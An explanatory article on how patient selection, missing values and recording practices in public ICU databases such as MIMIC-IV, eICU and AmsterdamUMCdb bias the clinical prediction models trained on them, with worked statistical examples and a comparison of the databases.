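# Sampling bias and missing data in public intensive care databases, and the models trained on them

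## What ICU databases record and what they leave out

An intensive care unit (ICU) cares for hospital patients whose organs are failing or may soon fail. Its staff watch each patient more closely than a ward can, and use machines and drugs to temporarily do the work of the lungs, kidneys or circulation. Marshall, Bosco and colleagues sort ICUs into three levels in *What is an intensive care unit?*, from units that offer oxygen, simple monitoring and extra nursing to regional centres with the full range of life support.

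Intensive care units monitor patients closely, which produces a great deal of data, and a few hospitals have released theirs to researchers. The best-known release is MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *Contribution of Open Access Databases to Intensive Care Medicine Research* (Kallout, 2025) counted 1,307 clinical studies published up to August 2022 that used MIMIC or any of three similar databases. Of these, 594 were prediction studies. These usually train a model, a program that learns from the records of past patients to estimate a new patient's risk, most often of death.

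The data in an ICU database can introduce errors into a model trained on it. The patients in the database may differ systematically from those on whom a hospital would use the model, a problem called sampling bias. The records also have gaps, many of which result from clinicians' decisions at the bedside.

### What goes into the record

Most of an ICU record comes from monitors, nurses and laboratories. Bedside monitors measure heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen continuously, but Feldman, Rohan and Chawla point out in *Discrete Heart Rate Values or Continuous Streams?* that the patient's chart keeps only snapshots. MIMIC's ICU chart records both the time each value applies to and the time bedside staff validated it (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023, *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*), so a person has usually checked a monitor reading before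 it enters the database.

Nurses also chart ventilator settings, mental status and much else in the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's digital file on the patient. The MIMIC table that holds these entries has more than 313 million rows (*The chartevents table*, MIMIC documentation). A hospital nurse enters about one data point a minute over a shift (Rossetti, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *The Golden Rule for AI Model Inputs of Nurse-Generated Data*). The EHR also holds laboratory results, but only for tests that a clinician ordered. These results cover the whole hospitalisation, while frequent vital signs exist only for the time in the ICU.

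Before a hospital shares ICU records, it has to remove the patients' identities. US privacy law accepts two methods, Expert Determination and Safe Harbor, which the US health department (HHS) explains in *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information*. Safe Harbor requires removing 18 kinds of identifier, including names and locations. The MIMIC team replaced patient numbers with random ones and moved all of a patient's dates into the future by the same number of days. This preserves the time between two blood tests but hides when they took place. Two patients with an admission date in 2130 may have been admitted years apart, and a researcher can place each only within a three-year band. In the current version, described in *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024), everyone over 89 falls into a single age group, and the team did no data cleaning,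 so implausible values may remain. Anyone who wants the data must complete a course on research with human participants and sign an agreement not to share the files or try to identify anyone.

### One patient, from the emergency department to a row

Patients treated outside the ICU have no ICU stay on record, however ill they are, so a model trained on ICU stays learns nothing from them. Suppose an 86-year-old woman comes to the emergency department with pneumonia. A nurse takes her vital signs every one to four hours, the routine that MIMIC's *The vitalsign table* documents, and a doctor then decides whether she needs an ICU bed. Demand for beds often exceeds supply, and *Triage decisions for ICU admission* (Blanch, Abillama and colleagues, 2016) advises giving preference to patients who would probably survive with intensive care and probably not without it. Very old patients are often not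 admitted. In the French hospitals studied in *Variability of Intensive Care Admission Decisions for the Very Elderly*, doctors admitted one in eight of the patients who met potential criteria for ICU admission, and those admitted had middling outcomes compared with all the candidates. If the woman goes to a ward, MIMIC's current version, which includes everyone who came through the Boston emergency department, would still hold her laboratory results and diagnoses, but not the frequent vital signs of an ICU chart.

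ICU databases leave out critically ill patients who are treated in general wards, and there are many of them. In *Hospital burden of critical illness across global settings*, Schell, Kayambankadzanja and colleagues (2025) examined every adult inpatient they could reach in eight hospitals in Malawi, Sri Lanka and Sweden. They found that 12% were critically ill and that 96% of those were in general wards. Even in Sweden, the figure was 94%. Their definition was broad, since one severely abnormal vital sign was enough to count as critically ill. Also, 41% of the critically ill Swedish patients had an order against resuscitation, so many of them were perhaps never candidates for an ICU. *The African Critical Illness Outcomes Study (ACIOS)*, which covered 180 hospitals in 22 countries or territories, found 69% of critically ill patients in general wards. This is partly because some countries have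 few ICU beds. Malawi has 0.1 per 100,000 people, and the United States has 35.

An American patient's chance of entering an ICU also depends on where they live. *Risk of Death Influences Regional Variation in Intensive Care Unit Admission Rates* (Cooke, 2016) covers 15 million hospital stays of people aged 65 or over on Medicare, the US public insurance for the elderly. The share of stays that included an ICU ranged from 8.2% to 49.3% across regions, after adjustment for age, sex, race and socioeconomic status. In the quarter of regions that used ICUs least, 20.7% of ICU patients died within 30 days, against 16.6% in the quarter that used them most. A model trained on data from a region with high ICU use therefore learns from patients who are, on average, less sick.

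Suppose Mrs. Harlan gets the bed. She looks stable, so nobody orders a lactate, a blood test whose result rises when tissues run short of oxygen, and the database has no value to record. That afternoon, a minute after her nurse examines her, the patient next door has a cardiac arrest. The nurse spends the next hour there and never writes up the examination. Rossetti and colleagues use nearly the same case to argue that missing data does not mean missed care. They also note that some US health systems have nurses chart only abnormal findings, while others require an explicit "normal". In a hospital of the first type, Mrs. Harlan's normal findings would not be recorded.

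At most hospitals, patient records stay in the hospital's own archive. The public intensive care databases cover one hospital in Boston, some 200 others across the United States and a handful elsewhere. The Boston database, MIMIC-IV, includes 364,627 people, of whom 223,452 were ever admitted to the hospital and 65,366 were ever in an ICU. Those 65,366 people account for 94,458 ICU stays, a stay being one continuous period in the unit. A patient who leaves the ICU for a ward and returns two days later has two stays, so a dataset with one row per stay includes that patient twice.

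Researchers make the final exclusions. In *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence*, Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022) aimed to use the older MIMIC-III to predict death within the week after a patient's first day. They kept adults who had survived at least 24 hours after ICU admission, which left a cohort (the patients who remain after a study's exclusions) of 36,296. The rule is sensible because the model needs a day of data, but it removes everyone who died in the first day. Each remaining patient became one row with 67 columns, one per laboratory test, holding the latest result from that day. On average, about 40 of the 67 columns had a value. Mrs. Harlan's row would have about 27 blanks, including the one for lactate.

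### Where bias enters

The patient's path shows three separate sources of bias. One is that the data leave out some patients, including those treated on wards, those in hospitals that share no data, and those who die on the first day. Another is missing information about the patients who are included.

The remaining source of bias is how staff and devices recorded the values that are present. Recording errors are easy to overlook because they leave no gap in the table, and adding patients or filling in missing values does not correct them. For example, a pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, is less accurate on darker skin. Perets, Stagno and colleagues (2024), in *Inherent Bias in Electronic Health Records*, a review of 116 studies, cite work that found more undetected low oxygen in Black patients than in White patients with the same reading.

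Perets and colleagues divide the sources of bias more finely, into six. Some of these, such as clinicians' unconscious stereotypes, act through several of the routes above. They also warn that a difference between groups does not by itself prove bias, and they excluded 45 papers that showed such a difference but offered no evidence that bias caused it.

### Why a value is missing

Statisticians classify missing data by what the probability that a value is missing depends on. For lactate, let *X*₂ be a patient's true lactate, *X*₁ the recorded data (such as blood pressure), and *O* = 1 if the lactate is recorded and 0 if it is not.

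- **Missing completely at random:** P(*O* = 1 | *X*₁, *X*₂) = P(*O* = 1). The tube breaks on the way to the laboratory. Any patient's tube could have broken.
- **Missing at random:** P(*O* = 1 | *X*₁, *X*₂) = P(*O* = 1 | *X*₁). The unit's protocol calls for a lactate whenever charted blood pressure falls below a limit. Gaps are common among patients with normal pressure, but among patients with the same pressure they have nothing to do with lactate.
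- **Missing not at random:** the chance still depends on *X*₂ after *X*₁ is known. A doctor orders the test because the patient's skin is cold and mottled, and nobody charts the skin. At the same blood pressure, the patients without a result tend to have lower lactates than the patients with one.

The middle name is unfortunate, since "at random" here allows gaps that are anything but haphazard, provided recorded facts account for them.

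A researcher can sometimes rule out the broken-tube case from the file, by showing that gaps are more common in some kinds of patient than in others, but cannot use the file to tell the other two cases apart. Suppose 40 of 100 patients with normal blood pressure have a lactate result, and those results average 2.0 millimoles per litre. If the gaps are at random, the other 60 patients average about 2.0 as well. If doctors skipped the test in patients who looked well, the other 60 might average 1.0, and the true mean for all 100 would be 1.4. The file contains the same 40 results and 60 blanks either way, so every statistic computed from it is the same. To find out which case applies, researchers have to ask the clinicians why they ordered the test, or run it on leftover blood from some of the 60 untested patients.

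Informative missingness is missing data that carries information about the patient. Jeanselme and colleagues found it in MIMIC-III, where patients who died by the eighth day had an average of 7.57 test orders in their first day, compared with 5.68 for the others. This is consistent with doctors monitoring sicker patients more closely, though the counts cannot establish the reason. But the patients who died had fewer *distinct* tests, 37.2 compared with 40.8. So a model given the number of orders would learn that more testing means a higher risk of death, while a model given only which of the 67 columns are blank could learn nearly the opposite.

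Nurses' charting contains similar signals. Rossetti and colleagues report that, in their team's earlier work, extra assessments, entries at odd hours and comments in optional fields predicted deterioration up to 48 hours before vital signs changed.

### Scoring a model

Researchers mostly judge these models by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that the model gives a random patient who died a higher risk than a random patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The example below has ten invented patients in two groups, at a hospital that sends extra help to anyone whose predicted risk is 0.50 or more.

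| Patient | Group | Predicted risk | Outcome | Extra help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.95 | died | yes |
| 2 | A | 0.90 | died | yes |
| 3 | B | 0.45 | died | no |
| 4 | A | 0.40 | survived | no |
| 5 | B | 0.35 | died | no |
| 6 | A | 0.30 | survived | no |
| 7 | A | 0.25 | survived | no |
| 8 | B | 0.20 | survived | no |
| 9 | B | 0.15 | survived | no |
| 10 | B | 0.05 | survived | no |

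Four deaths and six survivors make 24 pairs of one patient who died and one who survived. The model ranks the patient who died higher in 23 of them. The exception is patient 5, who died but ranks below patient 4, who survived. The AUROC is 23/24, or 0.96, which would usually be considered excellent.

The false negative rate is the share of deaths that the model fails to flag. It is 0 out of 2 in group A and 2 out of 2 in group B. Separate AUROCs for each group would not have revealed this difference, because the model ranks patients perfectly within each group and both AUROCs equal 1. The problem is calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and the rate at which the outcome occurs. Calibration looks fine over all ten patients, since the average prediction is 0.40 and 40% died. However, the average prediction is 0.56 in group A and 0.24 in group B, while 40% of each group died. The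 model overstates risk in group A and understates it in group B, so a single cut-off misses the deaths in group B. Lowering the cut-off to 0.33 would catch all four deaths in exchange for one false alarm, but the AUROC doesn't show that the cut-off needs to change.

Jeanselme and colleagues trained two models on MIMIC-III that differed only in how they filled in missing values. Their AUROCs were 0.742 and 0.738, a difference well within the margin of error. The researchers then assumed that the 30% of patients with the highest predicted risk would get priority care. Under that rule, the second model gave Black patients priority half as often as the first, and doubled the gap in false negative rate between them and everyone else. The test set had only about 3,600 patients, and the false negative rate for Black patients depends on the few among them who died. The exact size of the gap is therefore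 less certain than the finding that models with nearly identical AUROCs can differ in how they treat Black patients.

Published studies would rarely reveal such a gap. Of the 594 prediction studies that Kallout counted, 436 reported an AUROC, with a median of 0.84. Only 143 reported sensitivity (one minus the false negative rate) or specificity, the equivalent measure for survivors, and the tally of performance measures does not include calibration.

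## Comparing the public databases before choosing one

The choice of database determines which patients a model learns from and which of its errors researchers can find. For example, researchers cannot compare false negative rates between Black and White patients if the database does not record race. Researchers now have more databases to choose from. *Systematic Review and Comparison of Publicly Available ICU Data Sets* (Sauer, Dam and colleagues, 2022) found four public databases of adult intensive care, and *Sharing is caring* (Jagesar, Dam and colleagues, 2025) found seven.

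The table below lists the seven databases. A surgical admission follows an operation, and a medical admission is for any other illness, such as pneumonia. The shares of each for MIMIC-IV, eICU and AmsterdamUMCdb come from *Generalisability of deep learning-based early warning in the intensive care unit*, for which Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023) converted four of the databases to a common format. The shares for HiRID come from Sauer's review. Most of the years and sizes come from *Overview of public healthcare databases* (Delange, 2026).

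| Database and release | Place | Years | Hospitals | Size | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV 3.1 | Boston, US | 2008–2022 | 1 | 94,458 stays, 65,366 patients | 65% medical, 34% surgical |
| eICU 2.0 | United States | 2014–2015 | 208 | 200,859 stays, 139,367 patients | 79% medical, 19% surgical |
| NWICU 0.1.0 | Chicago, US | 2020–2022 | 12 | over 25,000 patients | all from the pandemic years |
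| AmsterdamUMCdb 1.0.2 | Netherlands | 2003–2016 | 1 | 23,106 admissions, 20,109 patients | 72% surgical, 21% medical |
| HiRID 1.1.1 | Bern, Switzerland | 2008–2016 | 1 | 33,905 admissions | 54% surgical, 46% medical |
| SICdb 1.0.8 | Salzburg, Austria | 2013–2021 | 1 | about 27,350 admissions | mostly around an operation |
| Zigong | Zigong, China | 2019–2020 | 1 | 2,790 patients | patients with infections only |

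eICU covers only hospitals in a Philips telehealth programme, and some of its stays were in step-down units, which provide a level of care between an ICU and a ward. SICdb covers only 41 of the 58 intensive and intermediate care beds at its hospital. Rodemund, Kokoefer and colleagues (2024), in *Salzburg Intensive Care database (SICdb), a freely accessible intensive care database*, explain that technical limitations excluded the other beds, and with them most of the internal medicine patients. The data therefore overstate the share of surgical cases in Salzburg and understate mortality. Every patient in the Zigong database has an infection, so a model trained on it alone cannot learn to tell infected patients from uninfected ones.

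Sources disagree on how many hospitals NWICU covers. Delange counts twelve in one Chicago network, while the Amsterdam intensivist Elbers (2026), in the talk *AmsterdamUMCdb*, lists it as a single centre. This needs to be resolved before training a model on some of its hospitals and testing it on the others.

### Releases change the patients

A database's name is not enough to identify the data in a study, because the data can change between releases. In MIMIC-IV 2.1, Johnson and colleagues removed 15,748 patients to keep as a private test set. Version 3.0 added the years 2020 to 2022 and increased the number of ICU stays from 73,181 to 94,458, so more than a fifth of the stays now come from the pandemic. Two models trained on different releases of MIMIC-IV may therefore have learned from rather different patients.

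A new release can also change which outcomes researchers can predict. Sauer and colleagues wrote in March 2022 that none of the databases recorded deaths outside the hospital. Three months later, MIMIC-IV 2.0 added state death records, and the number of ICU patients with a known date of death rose from 8,223 to 23,844. MIMIC-IV now includes deaths up to a year after a patient's last discharge, while SICdb includes deaths up to a year after admission.

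Small technical changes between versions of a database can also make a lot of data look missing. In MIMIC-IV 3.0, the code numbers for some laboratory tests changed by accident, and 3.1 restored them. A program that looked up one of these tests by its old number could have found no results in 3.0.

AmsterdamUMCdb is undergoing a much larger change. In June 2026, Elbers described a new version that combines three record systems and covers 78,000 admissions of 65,000 patients from 2003 to 2023. Its makers had released a first, limited version at a data-analysis event and expected to release the final one before the end of the year. The figures in the rest of this section describe the older, smaller version.

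*Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care Brazil (MIMIC-BR)* (Steil, Brandão Lima Vanhoz and colleagues, 2026) released the records of 30,599 adult ICU patients from the Einstein Hospital Israelita in Brazil. It would be a useful addition because six of the seven databases above come from the United States or Western Europe, but its table of deaths has only 46 rows. At 5.5%, the lowest death rate among the databases Sauer and colleagues compared, there would be nearly 1,700 deaths. Most deaths are therefore probably missing, and a mortality model trained on this release would mainly reflect that gap. The release also has about 44 laboratory results and vital signs per patient, compared with thousands of charted entries per patient in MIMIC.

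### Treatment and severity

Sauer and colleagues found the largest contrast between AmsterdamUMCdb and eICU. In AmsterdamUMCdb, 83% of patients were on a ventilator and 69% received vasopressors, drugs that raise dangerously low blood pressure. In eICU, the figures were 21% and 12%.

Part of this contrast comes from the type of patient. About a third of the Amsterdam patients came from heart surgery, and such patients commonly arrive in the unit still on a ventilator. Some of the contrast may also come from recording, because the eICU hospitals differ in how completely they reported their data, and a hospital that did not report its infusions would look like one that gave no vasopressors. Recording is unlikely to explain all of the contrast, though, because the contrast is large and the patients' outcomes differ as well.

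| | AmsterdamUMCdb | HiRID | MIMIC-IV | eICU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 35% | 36% | 44% | 46% |
| Median ICU stay | 24 hours | 24 hours | 48 hours | 42 hours |
| Died in the ICU, all patients | 9.9% | 6.1% | 8.6% | 5.5% |
| Died in the ICU, stays of 30 hours or more | 15.8% | 8.2% | 7.3% | 5.5% |
| Acute kidney injury | 18.6% | 23.2% | 41.7% | 37.9% |
| Sepsis | 4.2% | 6.6% | 5.6% | 4.7% |

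The third row comes from Sauer and colleagues and the others from Rockenschaub and colleagues. The two mortality rows differ because Rockenschaub and colleagues excluded short stays. This removed about half of the Amsterdam stays, many of them presumably those of patients who recovered quickly after surgery.

The overall death rates understate how much sicker the Amsterdam patients are. Planned admissions are safer than urgent ones, and Amsterdam has many more of them. Sauer and colleagues give the death rates separately: 6.8% of planned and 18.3% of urgent patients in Amsterdam, against 1.9% and 6.2% in eICU. The overall rates then imply that about 73% of Amsterdam patients and 16% of eICU patients were planned admissions. If Amsterdam had the eICU mix, its death rate would be

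0.16 × 6.8% + 0.84 × 18.3% ≈ 16.5%,

three times the rate in eICU. This calculation ignores patients whose admission type is unknown, but they could not close a gap of that size. Even a planned admission in Amsterdam was riskier than an urgent one in eICU.

One reason is probably that American hospitals admit people to intensive care when they are less severely ill, as Cooke found in the US regions that use ICUs most. The eICU records also include patients in step-down units.

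These differences change what a model learns from the same input. In eICU, the patients on ventilators are the sickest fifth, so a model would learn to treat ventilation as a strong sign of danger. In Amsterdam, five in six patients are ventilated, including many who will leave the next morning. A model trained on eICU that gave weight to ventilation would therefore raise the predicted risk of most patients there.

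The median age is 65 in all four databases, but women make up about 35% of patients in the European databases and 45% in the American ones. Surgery may account for some of this difference, since men have more heart operations, but the databases cannot show how many women in Amsterdam or Bern needed intensive care and did not get it.

Researchers should treat all of these percentages as dependent on each team's definitions. Sauer and colleagues report that 49% of patients in the Amsterdam database were surgical, while Rockenschaub and colleagues report 72% for the same release. Rockenschaub and colleagues exclude patients of unknown admission type, but including them only lowers the figure to about 68%. The rest of the difference must come from how each team classified admissions. For MIMIC-IV, the two teams report 50% and 65% medical patients, respectively. Sauer and colleagues warn against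 taking their values as "ground truth".

The databases also record measurements at different rates. HiRID averages 31.7 heart rate values per patient per hour, AmsterdamUMCdb 17.0 and MIMIC-IV 1.1. MIMIC keeps only the charted values, while HiRID keeps a monitor reading every two minutes, so the gap does not mean that Boston monitors its patients less. The standard deviation in Amsterdam is 29.8, larger than the mean, so some patients there have a reading nearly every minute and many have far fewer. Laboratory test rates vary less between databases, and those differences are more likely to reflect care. HiRID patients had 5.1 sodium results a day, and eICU patients had 1.6.

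### Checks that a database rules out

AmsterdamUMCdb and HiRID do not record race. A team that trains and tests a model only on these two databases cannot find out whether the model misses more deaths among Black patients, or whether a correction for that gap works. The team also cannot tell which patients' pulse oximeter readings may be less accurate because of darker skin.

The American databases record race, but not always completely enough to compare groups reliably. Rockenschaub and colleagues used MIMIC-IV data that included 8,223 stays by Black patients and 8,115 by patients of unknown race. If staff are less likely to record race for some patients, such as those who arrive unconscious, a comparison of the recorded groups will be biased.

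The groups can also be too small. There were 3,779 deaths in the mortality data from MIMIC-IV. If Black patients died at the same rate as everyone else, about 410 of those deaths were theirs, and a test set with a fifth of the stays would have about 82. Suppose the model misses 40% of them. The 95% margin of error on that false negative rate is

1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 82) ≈ 0.11,

or 11 percentage points either way. For Asian patients, with about 22 deaths in the test set, it is 20 points. A gap between Asian and White patients would have to be very large before this test could establish it. eICU has more than twice as many Black patients' stays, 19,867, which narrows the margin, though its lower death rate takes back part of the advantage.

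Other omissions rule out other checks:

- AmsterdamUMCdb and HiRID have no medical history, so nobody can test whether a model does worse for patients with, say, diabetes or long-standing kidney disease.
- HiRID assigns a new patient number to every admission. A researcher cannot recognise a readmission, and the same person can end up in both the training and the test data.
- AmsterdamUMCdb gives age only in bands, and SICdb rounds it to five years. This is good enough for a comparison of old and young patients but coarse for a model that uses age as an input.
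- The three-year bands in MIMIC-IV make it hard to test whether a model gets worse from one year to the next. SICdb keeps the year of admission. MIMIC-BR covers three consecutive years between 2015 and 2025 and does not disclose which ones.

Since release 3.0, MIMIC-IV has included more detailed insurance categories and the patient's main language where this is not English, which earlier releases recorded as a question mark. A team can therefore compare a model's errors between patients who could talk to staff in English and patients who perhaps could not. Linked collections add clinical notes and chest X-rays, but using each one reduces the sample. The X-rays exist only for patients who came through the emergency department between 2011 and 2016.

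### How recording shapes the outcome label

Training a model to predict an outcome requires a label for every past patient that records whether the outcome occurred. Death is fairly simple to label, although Rockenschaub and colleagues had to use ward transfers to work out whether patients in MIMIC-IV died in the ICU or elsewhere in the hospital. Most other outcomes are harder because no column in the database contains them. Researchers have to compute these labels from measurements, which hospitals record differently.

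Rockenschaub and colleagues found acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, in 18.6% of stays in AmsterdamUMCdb and 41.7% of stays in MIMIC-IV. They defined it using the criteria of KDIGO, an international group that writes guidelines for kidney disease.

1. Find the baseline creatinine. Creatinine is a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood, so the level rises when they fail. The baseline is the lowest value in the previous seven days.
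2. Apply the creatinine rule. The patient has kidney injury if the level reaches 1.5 times the baseline, or rises by at least 0.3 milligrams per decilitre within 48 hours.
3. Calculate the urine rate. Divide each recorded volume by the hours since the previous entry, then by the patient's weight. If the weight is missing, assume 75 kilograms.
4. Apply the urine rule. The patient has kidney injury if the rate stays below 0.5 millilitres per kilogram per hour for at least six hours.
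5. Leave out stays in which the injury began before the ICU or within the first six hours, and patients whose baseline creatinine was already above 4 milligrams per decilitre.

Either rule is enough to diagnose kidney injury, and both depend on what the staff recorded. When a patient's weight is missing, the urine output calculation assumes 75 kilograms. A woman who weighs 50 kilograms and passes 30 millilitres an hour has a normal rate of 0.6 millilitres per kilogram per hour, but the assumed weight gives 0.4, and after six hours she is wrongly classified as having kidney injury. A man who weighs 110 kilograms and passes 45 millilitres an hour has a rate of 0.41, but the assumed weight gives 0.6, so his low output goes unnoticed. Since women weigh less on average, missing weights would produce false cases mainly among women and missed cases mainly among men.

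Incomplete urine data can push the rate of kidney injury up or down. Rockenschaub and colleagues collected urine volumes under twelve codes in MIMIC-IV, five in AmsterdamUMCdb and two in eICU. A 70-kilogram patient who passes 60 millilitres every hour has a healthy rate of 0.86 millilitres per kilogram per hour. If nurses enter every second volume under an unlisted code, the calculation divides 60 millilitres by two hours and gives 0.43, a false case of kidney injury. If every volume is under an unlisted code, there is no urine rate, and the label depends on creatinine alone.

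The baseline also depends on how far back the records go. If a database includes blood tests from before ICU admission, researchers can see a rise that happened on the ward. When the records start at admission, the first value becomes the baseline even if it is already high, and the patient looks healthy until it rises further.

Rockenschaub and colleagues leave open whether differences like the gap between 18.6% and 41.7% reflect the populations, data quality or both. Some of the evidence points to the patients. The typical stay in MIMIC-IV was twice as long, which leaves more time for a kidney injury to appear and for urine output to stay low for six hours. Amsterdam also had many planned surgical patients, while Boston had more medical patients, who often arrive with damaged kidneys.

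But the Amsterdam patients were sicker by every other measure, with more vasopressor use and more deaths. Low blood pressure injures kidneys, so severity alone would predict more kidney injury in Amsterdam. Less frequent testing is also a poor explanation, since HiRID has the most frequent laboratory results but a kidney injury rate of only 23.2%, while the more sparsely recorded eICU has a rate of 37.9%.

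Step 5, which excluded patients who arrived with failing kidneys or had long-standing kidney failure, removed 13% of the stays from MIMIC-IV and less than 2% from AmsterdamUMCdb. Either far fewer patients reached the Amsterdam ICU with failing kidneys, which is hard to reconcile with their death rate, or the Dutch database did not record the condition. Incomplete records seem the more likely explanation for at least part of the difference, though Boston may also have had more patients with long-standing kidney failure.

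A researcher could look for the cause of the gap by running the comparison again in three ways: with only the creatinine rule, with only patients whose weight is recorded, and with only the first 24 hours of each stay. If the gap shrank a lot in the first two, the main cause would be differences in recording, and if it shrank in the third, it would be length of stay. Until someone does this, the two percentages are not estimates of how common kidney injury is in Dutch and American ICUs, and a model that learns the label in one place partly learns the charting habits there.

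The rates of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, are similar across the four databases, from 4.2% to 6.6%, but the label doesn't mean the same thing in all of them. The standard definition, Sepsis-3, requires signs of failing organs together with a suspected infection. For the Amsterdam and Boston databases, Rockenschaub and colleagues counted an infection as suspected when a patient received antibiotics and staff also sent a sample for culture. For eICU and HiRID, which is from Bern, they used antibiotics alone, because HiRID has no culture data and the culture data in eICU are unreliable.

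The antibiotic rule matters even more. Surgical patients often get a short course of antibiotics to prevent infection, so Rockenschaub and colleagues required three days of treatment to exclude these courses. They found sepsis in 6.6% of HiRID stays, while an earlier study by Moor and colleagues found it in as many as 37%. Rockenschaub and colleagues suspect the difference arose because the earlier study had no three-day requirement. They also found no sepsis cases in 80 of the 208 eICU hospitals. This is implausible for an ICU, so they excluded those hospitals from the sepsis analysis, removing 38% of the hospitals in the most varied of the databases.

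### The same laboratory value in different hospitals

Even a blood test result, which a laboratory measures, can mean different things in different groups of patients. Researchers studied 259,382 patients in five databases: MIMIC-III, eICU, AmsterdamUMCdb, one from a military hospital in Beijing and one from Tarragona in Spain. They took each patient's worst first-day value of creatinine, haemoglobin (the protein that carries oxygen in the blood), lactate and sodium. They then compared patients who died in the ICU with those who did best, meaning survivors whose stay was in the shortest quarter.

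The normal ranges printed on laboratory reports come from healthy people, and they described ICU patients poorly. In all five databases, most patients had haemoglobin below the normal range, including the ones who did best. In MIMIC and eICU, many of the patients who did best had raised lactate. Only sodium stayed reliably within its normal range among the patients who did best.

The researchers also measured how well each test separated the two groups, using an overlap score that is 1 when the groups have identical distributions and 0 when they share no values. For creatinine the overlap was 0.67 in Tarragona and 0.48 in Beijing, so creatinine separated the groups better in Beijing. For lactate it was 0.65 in MIMIC and 0.47 in Amsterdam. A model trained on the Amsterdam data would give lactate too much weight for MIMIC patients.

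The study did not adjust for the kind of patient, although 72% of admissions were planned in Amsterdam and 4% in Tarragona, so it cannot show that lactate itself behaves differently in the two cities. It also could not remove the effect of how often each hospital tests. The worst of five results will usually be more extreme than a single result from the same patient, so a hospital that tests more often will appear to have sicker patients. Whatever the cause of the differences, anyone choosing a database has to interpret its values in light of where they were recorded.

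### Questions to ask of a database

A suitable database depends on the use, and a team can work through the following questions before it downloads anything.

- *Do its patients resemble the ones on whom a hospital will use the model?* For a group of American community hospitals eICU is the closest match. For a European unit with much heart surgery, AmsterdamUMCdb or SICdb would be closer. For a hospital in Malawi none of the seven is close, and the team should plan to collect local data.
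- *Does it record the groups that the team wants to compare, and are there enough patients with the outcome in the smallest group?* The margin of error above takes a minute to calculate and can save months of work.
- *Are all the ingredients of the outcome label there, and recorded in the same way throughout?* For sepsis this means cultures as well as antibiotics. For kidney injury it means weights and every code for urine. Sauer and colleagues advise asking the people who maintain the database when in doubt.
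- *Does it follow patients for long enough?* A model of death within a year can use MIMIC-IV or SICdb. eICU ends at hospital discharge.
- *Will the hospital supply data as often as the database does?* A model trained on HiRID expects a heart rate every two minutes, and a hospital that charts once an hour cannot provide it.
- *Can one patient appear more than once?* This happens with readmissions, and also when a team merges databases. reprodICU, a program from the Charité hospital in Berlin, combines 469,822 admissions from seven public datasets into one format. It includes both MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, which overlap from 2008 to 2012, so a Boston patient from those years can appear twice unless the researcher removes one copy.
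- *Is there a second database for testing?* Sauer and colleagues recommend at least two. The label has to mean the same in both, or the test will mix the model's errors with differences in recording.
- *Can everyone on the team get access?* AmsterdamUMCdb requires the signature of a practising intensivist. SICdb and MIMIC-BR ask for a specific research question, which their makers review. Most of the others come through PhysioNet, a website that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs. According to PhysioNet's *Latest News* (2026), staffing changes are causing significant delays to new applications, and since July 2025 a US data security rule has obliged it to block certain datasets for users in China, Russia, Iran and some other countries. Its agreement also forbids sending the records to outside online services, which rules out many commercial language models.

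## Selecting patients and counting who drops out

After choosing a database, researchers decide which patients to keep. Most ICU studies use similar rules: adults only, first stay only, a minimum length of stay, enough recorded measurements and, for studies that compare groups, a known race. Older severity scores, which are formulas that estimate the risk of death from early measurements, had similar rules. *Case mix, outcome and length of stay*, which covers 129,647 British admissions, reports how many of them one such score, APACHE II, excludes. Stays under eight hours made up 8.6% of admissions, and readmissions made up 4.6%. Together with the remaining rules, these exclusions removed about 21% of admissions.

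Papers usually give the number of patients whom each rule removed and describe only the final cohort, so a reader cannot see which rule changed its make-up. Ellen, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Equiflow*, an article in PLOS Digital Health, present a free Python package that fills this gap. The researcher loads the full dataset, picks the variables to track, such as age and insurance, and applies the exclusions one at a time. After each exclusion the program reports the new make-up of the cohort and the standardised mean difference (SMD) from the step before. For a numerical variable with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*,

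SMD = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √((*s*₁² + *s*₂²) / 2).

An SMD of 0.3 means that the average moved by three tenths of a standard deviation. Ellen and colleagues suggest that an SMD above 0.1 or below −0.1 may be a meaningful change. Equiflow treats missing values as a separate category, so a researcher can also see whether missing data becomes more or less common. It shows these changes but does not correct them. Another package, ehrapy's *Cohort Tracking*, draws the same kind of chart.

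### Age

Nearly every study of adult intensive care excludes patients under 18, or in some cases under 15 or 16. In MIMIC-III this removes almost 8,000 patients, mostly newborns, which is appropriate for a model meant for adults.

An upper age limit is harder to defend. *Predicting Extubation Failure in Intensive Care* (2024), which predicts whether patients will cope once staff take them off a ventilator, leaves out everyone over 89 as "extremely elderly". This limit is convenient because MIMIC and eICU hide exact ages above 89 to de-identify patients, but a team can keep these patients with almost no extra work. Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita (2026), in *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, coded eICU's "> 89" as 90. Very old patients are already less likely to get an ICU bed, and excluding the few who did leaves a model with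 no training data on patients aged 90 or over.

### First stay only

*Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (2023) keeps only each patient's first stay because treatment during one stay affects the measurements in the next, and because a fair comparison with earlier scores, which used first stays, requires it. The rule also guarantees that no patient appears in both the training and test data.

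The rule removes repeat stays, and the patients who come back are sicker. Ellen and colleagues applied it to MIMIC-IV, reducing 94,458 stays to 65,366. The share of patients on Medicare fell from 54.9% to 52.7%, the share with private insurance rose from 26.0% to 28.2%, and ICU mortality fell from 8.0% to 7.5%. Every SMD was 0.07 or less, so the program would not flag any of these changes. The same counts imply that 2,647 of the 29,092 discarded stays (9.1%) ended in death, which is 35% of all ICU deaths in the database.

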